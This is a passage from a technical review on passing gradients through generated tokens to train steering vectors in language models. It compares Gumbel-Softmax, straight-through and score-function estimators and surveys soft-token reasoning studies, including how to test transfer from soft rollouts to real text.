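Gumbel-Softmax comes closer to a real choice. It adds Gumbel noise $g$ to the logits, as exact sampling does, but replaces the largest-sum rule with a softmax at temperature $\tau$:

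$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\ell_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\ell_j + g_j)/\tau)}$$

The weights $y_i$ then replace the probabilities in the soft token. At a low temperature, nearly all the weight falls on the word that exact sampling would have chosen with the same noise, while at a high temperature the weights even out.

Two groups published the method in 2016, in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (Jang, Gu and Poole) and *The Concrete Distribution* (Maddison, Mnih and Teh). *A Semi-Supervised Text Generation Framework Combining a Deep Transformer and a GAN* (Wang, 2025) cites both for it. Both papers keep the randomness in the noise, which doesn't depend on the model, so that gradients can flow to the logits.

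The derivative of one weight with respect to one logit is

$$\frac{\partial y_i}{\partial \ell_j} = \frac{y_i\,(\mathbf{1}[i=j] - y_j)}{\tau}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[i=j]$ is 1 if $i$ and $j$ are the same word and 0 otherwise. With two words, only the gap between their sums of logit and noise matters:

| Gap between the two sums | Temperature | Weight of the leading word | Derivative of that weight |
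|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00045 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.622 | 2.35 |

When the two words' scores differ by 1, a temperature of 1 gives a moderate gradient, but it is the gradient for a model that reads a blend of 73% one word and 27% the other. At a temperature of 0.1, the input is almost a real word, but hardly any gradient gets through. The gradient is large only in the rare cases where the noise brings the two scores close together.

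The choice of temperature trades bias against variance. A high temperature gives steady gradients, but for a different problem from the original one. At a low temperature, the gradients are nearly right on average but vary widely from one draw to the next. This variation is worse in longer texts, because a path through several generated tokens multiplies together one factor per token. At a temperature of 0.1, two close choices in a row give 2.35 × 2.35, or about 5.5, while a close choice followed by a clear one gives about 0.001.

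### The straight-through estimator

Qader, Portet and Labbé (2019), in *Semi-Supervised Neural Text Generation by Joint Learning of Natural Language Generation*, met the same obstacle while training two recurrent networks in a loop. One network wrote a restaurant description from a record of facts, and the other reconstructed the record from the description. The error arose at the second network, so its gradient had to pass through the written text to reach the first. Qader et al. considered Gumbel-Softmax but objected that the second network is meant to take real words as input.

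They used the straight-through version instead. The forward pass turns the weights into a single word, and the backward pass uses the gradient of the soft weights. In code, this takes one line:

$$\tilde y = y + \mathrm{stopgrad}(\mathrm{onehot}(\arg\max y) - y)$$

$\tilde y$ equals the discrete token because the two copies of $y$ cancel, but its gradient is that of $y$ because the term inside the stop-gradient is treated as a constant. When an intervention is trained this way, the loss is therefore computed on text the model could have written, while the gradient comes from a slightly different calculation. Qader and colleagues acknowledge that this mismatch biases the gradient estimate.

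On restaurant descriptions, training with the loop raised BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference texts, from 0.60 to between 0.63 and 0.64. On company descriptions, two of the four loss weightings lowered BLEU from 0.08 to 0.04 or less, and the best raised it to 0.09. The loop also let the networks learn from 32,000 extra unpaired restaurant examples, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the gradient's quality.

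The Gumbel noise is optional. Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Visual Generation Needs a Prologue*, train an image encoder to produce 16 discrete tokens that make the rest of an image easier to predict. They take the most probable token in the forward pass without adding noise. They compute the predictor's input as the weights times the embedding matrix, because a lookup by token number would give the same input but cut the gradient. With these tokens, gFID without guidance, a distance between generated and real images, fell from 21.01 to 10.75. This is strong evidence that gradients through discrete tokens can train a useful representation. But the encoder produces all 16 tokens from the image together, so the gradient doesn't pass through a chain in which each token depends on the last.

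### Keeping real tokens with score-function gradients

Score-function gradients, often called REINFORCE after an early algorithm, need no soft tokens. They rest on the identity $\nabla P = P\,\nabla \log P$, which turns the missing sum into an average over texts the model writes:

$$\sum_y f(y)\,\nabla_v P_v(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P_v}\left[f(y)\,\nabla_v \log P_v(y)\right]$$

The researcher samples texts from the steered model, scores each one, and changes the intervention to make high-scoring texts more probable. Because each text is already finished, the researcher can compute the gradient of $\log P_v(y)$ by teacher forcing, in one parallel pass. The text supplied for teacher forcing is the model's own sample, and its score determines whether training makes that text more or less likely.

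The estimate is unbiased, and the score can come from any source, such as another model, a program that checks the arithmetic, or a human rater. A soft-token gradient needs a scoring function that is differentiable and accepts soft tokens as input. If a second model computes the score, it must also share the first model's vocabulary, or the soft tokens' weights have no matching embeddings.

The drawback is noise, because a good score raises the probability of every token in the text, including those that had nothing to do with the result, and it takes many samples to average this out. *A Compressive-Expressive Communication Framework for Compositional Representations* (2025) trains generated messages with straight-through Gumbel-Softmax instead of REINFORCE, which it describes as either very computationally demanding, because the number of possible messages explodes, or very noisy. *GRADE*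 (Nel, 2026) proposes the same replacement for training large language models on human preferences.

Subtracting a baseline, such as the average score of other samples, reduces noise in the gradient estimate. It adds no bias if the baseline for a text doesn't depend on that text. Including the text's own score in an average over 16 samples shrinks the expected gradient by a sixteenth but doesn't change its direction.

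### One gradient, estimated several ways

In the earlier example, the model generates token A or B with probability 0.5 each, then answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B. If an intervention changes only the logit of A, the true derivative of the overall probability of "yes" with respect to that logit is 0.5 × 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.2) = 0.175.

The soft methods also depend on how the model responds to a blend. Suppose that when A has a share $w$ of the input, the chance of "yes" is $0.2 + 0.7w^4$. This formula matches the real tokens at $w = 0$ and $w = 1$ but stays low in between. It is invented to make the bias visible, and a real model's response could have any shape.

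| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Probability-weighted soft token | 0.088 | 0 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.093 | 0.08 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.173 | 0.49 |
| Straight-through, temperature 1 | 0.233 | 0.28 |
| Straight-through, temperature 0.1 | 0.347 | 1.23 |
| Score function, sampled answers scored 1 or 0 | 0.175 | 0.33 |
| Score function with a baseline of 0.55 | 0.175 | 0.18 |

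Lowering the temperature brings the Gumbel-Softmax estimate close to the true gradient, but it then needs about 780 samples to reduce its standard error to a tenth of the gradient. The score function needs about 350 samples for the same precision, or 100 with the baseline.

Lowering the temperature makes the straight-through estimator's bias worse in this example. The estimator measures the slope of the response only at real tokens, where it is 2.8 for A and 0 for B. The average slope is 1.4, but switching from B to A raises the chance of "yes" by only 0.7, so the estimate approaches twice the true gradient as the temperature falls. The size of the error depends on the model. If the model's response to blends were linear, the bias would vanish at low temperatures.

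The score function does well here partly because there is only one choice to make. In a text of a hundred tokens, its estimate for an early intervention also includes noise from all the later choices. The soft gradient has a different problem in long texts, because its bias and bursts pass from token to token. The example therefore can't show which method is better for a long continuation.

Even a perfect gradient is accurate only for small changes. Raising the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.8 takes an increase of about 1.39 in its logit. With a gradient of 0.175, the predicted rise in the chance of "yes" is 1.39 × 0.175 = 0.24, but the actual rise is 0.21. For attribution, gradients are therefore best used to shortlist activations, which the researcher can then patch in free generation.

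### Training an intervention through its own continuation

With these parts, a researcher could train an intervention at step $t$ on what the model writes over the next $k$ tokens:

1. Run the model on the prompt with its weights frozen. At step $t$, apply the intervention, for example by adding the vector $v$ or patching a subspace with a learned rotation. Keep gradient tracking on, including for the hidden state or the cached keys and values.
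2. Add fresh Gumbel noise to the next-token logits and apply the softmax at temperature $\tau$.
3. Multiply the resulting weights by the embedding matrix and feed the soft token to the model, which also reads its stored state. For the straight-through version, use the discrete token in the forward pass.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model has read $k$ soft tokens.
5. Compute a loss on the result, such as the negative log probability of the desired answer at the next position.
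6. Backpropagate from the loss to $v$, through both the state and the soft tokens, and update $v$.
7. Repeat with other prompts and new noise. Then test the finished intervention in free-running generation, with real tokens and prompts that the training didn't use.

Generation software usually turns off gradient tracking or stores the cache as plain numbers, and either breaks step 1. A stop-gradient on the cache blocks gradients through the state path, and a stop-gradient on the soft tokens blocks them through the token path.

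The second of these can also be used to measure how much of the gradient passes through each path. The researcher runs the backward pass twice, once in full and once with a stop-gradient on every soft token. The second run gives the gradient through the state path alone, and subtracting it from the full gradient gives the gradient through the token path. The two parts always add up exactly to the whole because a derivative is a sum over routes, whereas the effects of a large intervention need not add up. The full gradient includes the token path, so it could also optimise vectors at the last-layer locations that Nwadike and colleagues had to leave out.

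#### What it costs

Fahes and colleagues count $n+1$ sequential forward passes for $n$ soft tokens when each token depends on the previous one. Each token takes one pass to produce, and it takes one more to process the last token. A hundred soft tokens therefore need 101 passes, whereas teacher forcing needs one. The backward pass goes through the same chain in reverse, so it can't run in parallel over positions either.

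The program also has to store every intermediate activation until the backward pass. Suppose a model has 28 layers and each stores twenty vectors of 4,096 numbers per position, at two bytes a number. That is about 4.6 megabytes per token, or 4.6 gigabytes for a continuation of a thousand tokens. The program can instead store fewer activations and recompute the rest, which takes more time.

Score-function training also generates text one token at a time, but without storing anything for the backward pass. It then runs one parallel pass with gradient tracking per text. That pass needs a similar amount of memory, but there is no long sequential backward pass.

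*Pushing Paraphrase Away from Original Sentence* (Lin and Wan, 2021) trained a recurrent network to paraphrase a sentence and then paraphrase its own paraphrase. The first round used teacher forcing. No correct text was available for the second round, so it used Gumbel-Softmax instead and fed each soft token back as the next input. A back-translation model then tried to recover the original sentence, and the gradient of its error passed back through the generated words.

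Lin and Wan cut sentences to 20 words and trained only two rounds, because more rounds took a lot of computing power and barely improved the results. They describe raising the temperature during training, but their printed formula lowers it from about 1 to 0.2 over 30 passes through the data. Lowering it makes sense because it gives steady gradients early in training and inputs closer to real words later.

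### Interventions trained on the model's own text

No published study appears to have trained a steering vector or an aligned subspace by backpropagating through soft tokens in this way. The procedure is a proposal that combines tested techniques. Lin and Wan passed gradients through a network's generated text when it was fed back as input, and Nel's method does so for a large language model, but both train the model's weights. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* uses Gumbel-Softmax to backpropagate a reward through whole trajectories in models for DNA and protein design. None of these results shows that the gradient would be useful for training an intervention at a single step.

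Researchers have, however, trained interventions on a model's own text with score-function gradients. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, add a separate vector $u_t$ at each generated position, just before the logits, where it can affect later text only through the token path. For each update, they sample $K$ responses and compute

$$g_t = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} (R_i - \bar R_i)\,W^{\top}\left(e_{y_t^{(i)}} - p_t^{(i)}\right)$$

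Here $R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, $\bar R_i$ is the average reward of the other responses, and $W$ is the matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits. The last bracket is the chosen token's one-hot vector minus the model's probabilities. The update needs no backpropagation through the transformer, because the formula contains only $W$ and quantities the model has already computed.

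Entesari and colleagues also penalise vectors that push the text too far from the original model's. They measure this distance by KL divergence over whole responses. Its exact gradient has one term for the direct effect of $u_t$ on the choice at position $t$, and another for its indirect effect on later positions through the changed text. They leave out the indirect term because estimates of it are noisy, and they prove that its size is at most proportional to the squared lengths of the later vectors. The indirect term is therefore negligible beside the direct term when the vectors are small, but the proof doesn't guarantee this for strong steering. The reward part of the update still covers later effects, since the reward scores the whole response.

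The method achieved the highest average reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, in models of roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters. The reward was measured on the best response found during the search. This supports using the method to get good answers, but vectors that are each fitted to a single position in a single prompt reveal little about how the model works in general.

#### A vector that learned to write "To"

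In *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) trained vectors in order to interpret them. They added one vector to the output of one layer at every token, froze the rest of the model, and rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. Each update used 16 generated solutions for each of 128 prompts, or 2,048 texts. The solutions could run to thousands of tokens, far more than in the early Gumbel-Softmax systems.

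In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, vectors at most of the layers improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The last-layer vector alone closed more than half of the gap between the original model and one with all its weights trained. Like the vectors of Entesari and colleagues, this vector affects later text only through the tokens it changes.

Sinii and colleagues found that the vector mainly raised the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. They then applied the test for the token path described earlier, putting "To" at the end of each prompt and letting the unsteered model continue. Accuracy rose by 10 to 11 percentage points, about three-quarters of the gain from the vector, so this one word accounts for most of the effect.

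In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the last-layer vector helped less and mainly made "Step" more likely. Under greedy decoding, adding "Step" to the prompt worked better than the vector. Sinii and colleagues suggest that because the vector acts at every position, it also disturbs later words that needed no change. An intervention trained to act at only one position would avoid that problem.

The vector one layer earlier produced a larger gain in Qwen. It too favoured "To", and it also promoted words about the process, such as "calculations" instead of "solution". It worked mostly through the last layer's feed-forward part and changed the attention patterns little.

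These results show that a training signal from the end of a long text can reach a small intervention, and that researchers can sometimes explain what the intervention learned. The reward measured mathematical accuracy, but the easiest way to raise it at the last layer was to change the opening word. A vector trained on a late outcome may therefore have little to do with the concept the researcher had in mind, so it needs the same token-path test before anyone interprets it.

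### Combining the two kinds of gradient

Some methods use gradients only to suggest changes. Frost training, from *Cross-Entropy Games and Frost Training* (2026), uses gradients with respect to the tokens to propose edits to a sampled text. It then computes the exact reward of each edited text, keeps those that pass, and uses them in a score-function update. Checking the reward removes edits that look good by the gradient but not by the exact reward. The update is still biased, because the accepted texts no longer come from the model's own distribution.

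Other methods keep the soft tokens but drop the long backward pass. *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (2025) points out that Gumbel-Softmax gives each random soft token a well-defined probability density. The training procedure can therefore compare how likely a soft token is before and after an update, as it would for a word, and apply score-function methods. Feeding back the raw hidden state doesn't allow this, because it involves no random choices to reinforce. *SofT-GRPO* (2025) similarly trains models that reason in soft tokens, and uses the Gumbel noise to assign credit for the reward to the underlying token probabilities.

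This second combination removes the bias of the soft gradient, but the gradient it estimates is still that of a model reading soft tokens. That is a clear disadvantage when the intervention is on a model that will write ordinary text. A researcher who can draw enough samples would do better to use real tokens. Soft gradients are more attractive for short continuations, where there are few passes and the researcher can check the gradients' direction against a score-function estimate before relying on them.

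## Do soft tokens show what the model would do with real ones?

A gradient through soft tokens is computed with averages of token embeddings as input, but the researcher usually wants to change what the model does when it is given real tokens. During training, each input was the embedding of a single token, so the model may respond to an average differently from how it responds to any of the tokens in it. Since each soft token depends on the previous ones, the difference may compound over a long rollout.

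Suppose a model answers a question with "yes" in half its runs and "no" in the other half, then always repeats its answer. Every real text is "yes yes" or "no no". In a soft rollout, the model reads a blend of half "yes" and half "no", which no real run contains. If it responds to the blend with the exact average of its responses to the two words, the second soft token is the same blend. Now suppose a later step computes the probability that the two words agree. In real runs, the result is always 1. In the soft rollout, the two blends fit "yes no" as well as "yes yes", so a step that averages over the words in each blend gives 0.5.

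Soft tokens can therefore lose information about which words go together, even if the model handles each blend perfectly. A real model may also handle the blends badly. According to *SofT-GRPO*, models can read soft tokens without further training because these tokens stay within the convex hull of the embeddings, the set of all their weighted averages. But ordinary training covers only single embeddings, not the space between them. The paper suggests that a model's reasoning may degrade or become repetitive when soft tokens are unlike its training inputs.

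### Averaging over texts in a single run

Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Thinking*, had ordinary language models reason in soft tokens without retraining them. The model feeds each soft token back as its next input until the most probable token is the one that ends the reasoning, then writes its answer in real words. They justify the method as an approximation to averaging over every text the model might have written. For the first reasoning token, the approximation is

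$$\sum_w p_w\,F(e_w) \approx F(\bar e)$$

Here $F$ gives the probability of a given answer after the model reads an input vector, $p_w$ and $e_w$ are the probability and embedding of word $w$, and $\bar e$ is the soft token. Repeating the approximation for each later token replaces an exponential number of texts with one soft run. The approximation would be exact if the probability of the answer changed linearly with each input. It doesn't change linearly in the yes-no example, because the first word affects both the second word and the comparison between them, and the product of two linear responses isn't linear.

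In practice, long soft runs could collapse into repetition. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to unfamiliar inputs and added a rule called Cold Stop, which ends the reasoning after the model has been very confident for a set number of consecutive steps. They compared several inputs on QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, using the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The program cut off each run at 32,768 tokens:

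| Input at each reasoning step | Correct | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| The previous hidden state | 0% | 32,768 |
| Equal average of the five most probable tokens | 6.7% | 30,802 |
| Soft token, without Cold Stop | 73.3% | 12,991 |
| Soft token, with Cold Stop | 83.3% | 11,445 |

Ordinary sampling scored 76.9% and greedy decoding 80.0%, so soft tokens did better only with Cold Stop. The advantage over sampling is about two problems. Zhang and colleagues also report the best of many Cold Stop settings. A fairer comparison would apply a similar stopping rule to ordinary text as well.

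The failure of the equal average is more informative. When the model assigns nearly all the probability to one next word, this average still gives four-fifths of the weight to words with almost none. A probability-weighted soft token is close to a real one at such steps, which may be why the model can usually interpret it.

### Which word does the model follow?

*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* compares a model's next prediction after a soft token with its predictions after the soft token's most probable word alone and after its second most probable word alone. The researchers ran QwQ-32B with soft tokens on the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, which gave nearly a million reasoning steps. The prediction after the soft token was nearly identical to the one after the most probable word, but it often differed from the one after the second most probable word by almost as much as two predictions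 can.

Many of these soft tokens probably gave one word nearly all the weight, so the similarity isn't surprising in those cases. The researchers therefore also selected steps where the top two words led to different predictions, and set their weights to 0.6 and 0.4 by hand. They used the logit lens, which turns the hidden state at each layer into a list of likely next words. Words associated with each input appeared in the first two or three layers. In later layers, words associated with the heavier input took over and the others faded.

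A model that follows only the heavier word would give misleading results in a soft rollout. Take the earlier model that answers "yes" with probability 0.9 after A and 0.2 after B:

| Intervention | "Yes" in real runs | "Yes" if the model follows the heavier word |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of A rises from 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.62 to 0.76 | 0.90 to 0.90 |
| Chance of A rises from 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.515 to 0.585 | 0.20 to 0.90 |

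The soft rollout misses the larger effect and overstates the smaller one tenfold. Greedy decoding has the same weakness. A real model might not switch this sharply, but the test with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 suggests that its response is far from linear.

The accuracy of soft reasoning fits this explanation for two of the three models tested. These are average scores on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

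| Model | Greedy decoding | Sampling | Plain soft tokens | Soft tokens with Gumbel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 71.6% | 78.5% | 72.1% | 79.6% |
| QwQ-32B | 82.6% | 82.4% | 80.1% | 83.0% |
| Skywork-OR1-32B | 76.9% | 83.0% | 79.2% | 83.4% |

Plain soft tokens did worse than sampling in all three models. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues, even though the researchers used that group's program. The tuning of Cold Stop may explain part of the disagreement.

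Adding Gumbel noise to the soft tokens, as in Gumbel-Softmax, raised every average slightly above that of sampling. The noise makes the word with the most weight in each soft token an exact sample from the model's probabilities, whatever the temperature. If the model mostly follows that word, a noisy soft run is close to an ordinary sampled run. The improvement over plain soft tokens is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the other words in the blend. The advantage over sampling is better evidence, but it is at most about one percentage point, and the researchers chose the noise temperature after trying several.

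### Training a model on soft tokens

If the problem is that soft tokens are unfamiliar, training the model on them might help. Fahes and colleagues tested this in Soft Teacher Forcing, which they designed to improve ordinary fine-tuning. The model trains on blends of the true embeddings and soft tokens. They compute the soft tokens in one pass over the correct text, so no soft token depends on another, and draw each blend's weight at random, usually close to 0 or 1.

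They fine-tuned Gemma2-2B, a small language model, on four sets of mathematics problems and compared several methods over five runs each:

| Training and reasoning method | GSM8K | MATH | MathQA | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary teacher forcing | 44.70% | 14.44% | 59.86% | 38.19% |
| Soft Teacher Forcing | 49.28% | 16.20% | 61.49% | 42.06% |
| Soft Thinking, in generation only | 41.62% | 11.44% | 57.71% | 36.69% |
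| Soft Thinking, also in training | 44.70% | 13.12% | 54.69% | 37.64% |
| Coconut | 13.59% | 10.08% | 45.16% | 34.96% |
| Answer only, no reasoning | 14.00% | 12.40% | 49.92% | 40.71% |

Soft Teacher Forcing also improved GSM8K accuracy in all seven models tested, by 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points. The gain depends on how long the models train, and Fahes and colleagues chose the best training length separately for each method. When both methods trained equally long, the difference on Gemma3-1B ranged from a loss of 0.53 points to a gain of 3.75.

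On GSM8K, the benefit doesn't depend much on blending many possible words. When Fahes and colleagues mixed the true embedding with only the model's top prediction, accuracy reached 48.35%, achieving about four-fifths of the full gain. On MATH, though, this version did worse than ordinary teacher forcing. Adding random noise to the true embeddings raised GSM8K accuracy to 45.55% at best, so the model's own predictions contribute something beyond noise.

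*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, which feeds the last hidden state back as the next input without turning it into word probabilities, so the input can fall outside the convex hull of the embeddings. Hao and colleagues trained models to reason this way and report that it outperformed written reasoning on some logic tasks that require searching through alternatives. In Fahes and colleagues' tests, Coconut did worse than a model trained to answer without reasoning. When they translated its hidden states into words, they mostly found the marker that introduces the answer, repeated several times. These results come from one model trained in one way, so they don't rule out better versions.

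#### Soft training, real generation

Fahes and colleagues also varied what the trained models read when they generated solutions to GSM8K problems. This comparison uses soft tokens made from the full vocabulary, while the higher score of 49.28% comes from using only the top five words:

| Input during generation | Ordinary teacher forcing | Soft Teacher Forcing |
|---|---|---|
| Real tokens | 44.70% | 48.52% |
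| Half real, half soft | 43.99% | 46.50% |
| Soft tokens | 41.62% | 43.31% |
| One mixed step, then real tokens | 44.49% | 48.72% |

Switching from real to soft tokens lowered accuracy by 3.1 points for the ordinary model and 5.2 points for the model trained on mixtures, so training on soft tokens did not close the gap. The second model was trained on soft tokens computed from the correct solution, but during generation it computed each soft token from earlier soft tokens. The accuracy figures may also understate how often runs with real and soft tokens disagree, because a problem solved only with real tokens offsets one solved only with soft tokens.

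In another experiment, Fahes and colleagues produced the soft tokens for training one after another, each from the previous ones. Accuracy fell as the number of passes grew beyond a few. They suspect this is because the training moved too far from teacher forcing. The training targets may also have contributed. A soft run could start on a different solution while the target was still the next word of the reference solution, so the model would learn from mismatched inputs and targets even if it could process soft tokens well.

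This experiment is the closest they come to the rollouts needed to train an intervention. Their standard method stops the gradient at the soft tokens, so it doesn't train through generation. That method's success is evidence that soft inputs can be useful in training, but it doesn't show that a gradient through a long soft rollout would point in the right direction for real text.

### Reinforcement learning with soft tokens

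A method that trains on soft rollouts has to produce something that works with real tokens. Butt, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025), in *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths*, tested this with reinforcement learning. Plain soft tokens have no randomness, which is a problem for score-function training, as *Multiplex Thinking* (2026) also points out. Butt and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to each soft token:

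$$\tilde h_t = h_t + \sigma\,\varepsilon_t$$

Here $h_t$ is the soft token, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $\sigma$ sets its size. The log probability density of the noisy input $\tilde h_t$ is $-\|\tilde h_t - h_t\|^2 / 2\sigma^2$ plus a constant, so a score-function update can make inputs that led to correct answers more likely. This update doesn't have to backpropagate through the whole chain of generated inputs, and Butt and colleagues could train on reasoning hundreds of tokens long. They note that full backpropagation had limited Coconut to six continuous steps.

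They trained one set of models on real tokens, one on soft tokens made at a temperature of 0.5, and one on "fuzzy" tokens made at a temperature of 0.0001. Before noise is added, a fuzzy token is almost the embedding of a single word. They then tested each model with real, soft and fuzzy reasoning, with and without randomness. Reasoning with real tokens generally worked best, whichever kind the model had trained on.

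These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B after training on GSM8K, with real tokens in the test:

| Tokens used in training | One greedy answer | At least one of 32 samples correct |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 71.4% | 96.8% |
| Real | 75.9% | 94.1% |
| Fuzzy | 76.7% | 97.4% |
| Soft | 77.2% | 97.9% |

The improvement from 71.4% to 77.2% is good evidence that what a model learns in soft rollouts can carry over to real text. But fuzzy tokens worked about as well, so the model may have learned mainly from the leading word. The transfer was also weaker on harder problems. After training on MATH, the soft version scored 44.5% on a MATH test set, compared with 49.1% for the version trained on real tokens and 38.0% without training.

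When Butt and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on GSM8K with real tokens, its greedy accuracy on MATH problems fell from 44.4% to 20.2%. After training with soft tokens, it was 44.7%. They interpret this as better generalisation, but soft training also left greedy accuracy on GSM8K unchanged at 82.6%, so it may have avoided the drop on MATH because it changed the model less.

They also found that soft and real rollouts differed before any training. When the original Llama models sampled real tokens at a temperature of 1, their uncertainty about the next word rose sharply as the reasoning went on, but it did not with soft or fuzzy tokens. A researcher who looked only at soft rollouts would miss that instability and might wrongly conclude that an intervention has no effect on it.

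*Learning to Reason with Mixture of Tokens* (2025) similarly uses blends of tokens in training to widen the model's exploration, but uses ordinary tokens at test time.

### Intervening on continuous reasoning steps

Some models reason in continuous steps by design, so researchers can study interventions on those steps without approximating a choice of words. In *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) did this with Coconut and with CODI, a method that trains continuous steps to match the hidden states of a model with written reasoning. They used versions of GPT-2, Llama and Qwen, each with six continuous steps. In each trial they set the state at one step to zero, let the model recompute the later steps, and checked whether its answer changed.

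Setting a step's hidden state to zero changed the answer in roughly 10% to 20% of GSM8K problems for several models, and mostly in fewer than 10% of CommonsenseQA questions. In some models, the middle steps mattered most. Zero is an unusual value for a hidden state, so it may have changed some answers by disrupting the model rather than by removing specific information. Li and colleagues tried five other replacements, including average states and random noise, and found similar patterns across the steps.

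To measure the influence of step $t$ on a later step $s$, they intervened at $t$, stopped the reasoning at $s$, and compared the model's predictions of the correct answer with those from an unaltered run:

$$W_{t,s} = \mathbb{E}_i\left[\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{u=1}^{|y_i|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(p^{(s)}_{\text{base}}(\cdot \mid y_{i,<u})\;\|\;p^{(s)}_{\mathrm{do}(t)}(\cdot \mid y_{i,<u})\right)\right]$$

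Here $y_i$ is the correct answer to problem $i$, and $y_{i,<u}$ is the part of it before token $u$. The readout uses teacher forcing, so both runs read the same answer tokens. Li and colleagues chose this to avoid sampling noise, since a short sampled answer can vary a lot between runs. The design fixes only the answer tokens, so the reasoning steps between $t$ and $s$ can still change, and the measure includes any effects that pass through them.

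In the resulting graphs, written reasoning looked like a chain, with each step mainly affecting the next. The continuous models had many strong links from early steps to much later ones, which Li and colleagues interpret as influence bypassing the steps in between. The measure can't establish this, because it includes effects that pass through every intermediate step. Suppose each step depends only on the previous one and multiplies any change by 1.5. A change of 1 at step 1 becomes 1.5 at step 2 and about 7.6 at step 6. If the readout is equally sensitive at every step, step 1 has its largest measured influence on step 6, although the two have no direct link. To test for a direct link, researchers would have to hold steps 2 to 5 at their values from the unaltered run.

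The comparison with written reasoning is also uneven. Li and colleagues represent each written step by the last-layer state at its final token. Changing that state can affect later text only by changing the next token, whereas Coconut feeds the last-layer state back in as the next input.

#### Committed or undecided?

They also looked for real cases of the half-yes, half-no state. They took yes-or-no questions that a model answered differently in different sampled runs, and estimated the probability of each answer at every reasoning step. Their score was the smaller of the two probabilities, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0 for full commitment to one answer.

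When Li and colleagues measured these probabilities by teacher forcing the possible answers, the score was low from the first step, as if the model had already decided. When they used a separate probe of the hidden states, the score was much higher and dropped only at the last step, so the state may retain information about the answer the model is going to reject. As with the rhymes that probes could predict in Qwen and Llama, this doesn't mean the model uses the information. These experiments also don't show how an ordinary model would respond to soft tokens, because the models tested had been trained on continuous steps.

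### Testing a learned intervention on real text

A researcher who has trained a steering vector through soft tokens can freeze it and then sample ordinary text with and without it. If correct answers rise from 40% to 60% in soft rollouts but only to 43% in real ones, most of the gain depended on the soft inputs. Each steered run needs an unsteered baseline with the same kind of input, because comparing a steered soft run with an unsteered real run would mix the effect of the vector with the effect of changing the input. That change alone lowered the score of Fahes and colleagues' ordinary model by 3.1 points.

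Using the same Gumbel noise in the soft and real runs shows where they separate. At the first generated position, the word with the most weight in the soft token always matches the sampled word. Later positions may differ because the model has received different inputs in the two runs. The position of the first mismatch indicates how long the soft run stays close to the real one.

Varying the temperature is another useful test, because with Gumbel noise the soft run approaches ordinary sampling as the temperature falls. In the earlier example, A and B were equally likely and the invented chance of "yes" after a blend with a share $w$ of A was $0.2 + 0.7w^4$:

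| Input | Average chance of "yes" |
|---|---|
| Probability-weighted soft token | 0.24 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 1 | 0.34 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 0.5 | 0.41 |
| Gumbel-Softmax, temperature 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Real tokens | 0.55 |

A researcher can lower the temperature and see whether the intervention's effect settles. An effect that appears at a temperature of 1 and vanishes at 0.1 probably depends on blending tokens. Without Gumbel noise, lowering the temperature brings the soft run closer to greedy decoding, so agreement at a low temperature is weak evidence about sampled text.

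Researchers should also test the effect of rollout length, because small mismatches at each step can build up. If the word with the most weight in the soft token matches the real one 99% of the time at each step, 95% of runs will have matched at every step so far after five steps, but only 37% after a hundred. A vector trained on ten soft tokens should therefore be tested on much longer real continuations. Researchers can also gradually increase the number of soft tokens to see when the predicted effect starts to differ from the real one.

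Published work has done parts of this, though not for interventions of this kind:

| Work | Comparison with real tokens | Temperature | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Butt and colleagues | Tested every trained model with real, soft and fuzzy tokens | Varied from 0.0001 to 0.1 | Trained on up to 128 reasoning tokens for GSM8K, tested on up to 512 |
| Fahes and colleagues | Compared four kinds of input during generation | Not varied | Increased the number of sequential soft passes in training |
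| *LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* | Compared single steps and full runs | Varied from 0.3 to 0.9, with Gumbel noise | No separate test of length |
| Zhang and colleagues | Compared full runs | Fixed at 0.6 | Reported collapse in long runs |
| Li and colleagues | Compared continuous steps with separately trained models that reason in text | Not varied | Six steps throughout |

Butt and colleagues come closest to covering all three tests. They report that training was robust across the temperatures they varied, but all of those temperatures give nearly real tokens, and the range excludes their main soft setting of 0.5. They allowed longer outputs at test time, which shows that the trained models can write more in real tokens but doesn't show that soft and real rollouts stay close over that length. They also trained the models' weights, which can adapt in many more ways than a single steering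 vector. Nobody appears to have run these tests on a steering vector or aligned subspace trained through soft tokens.
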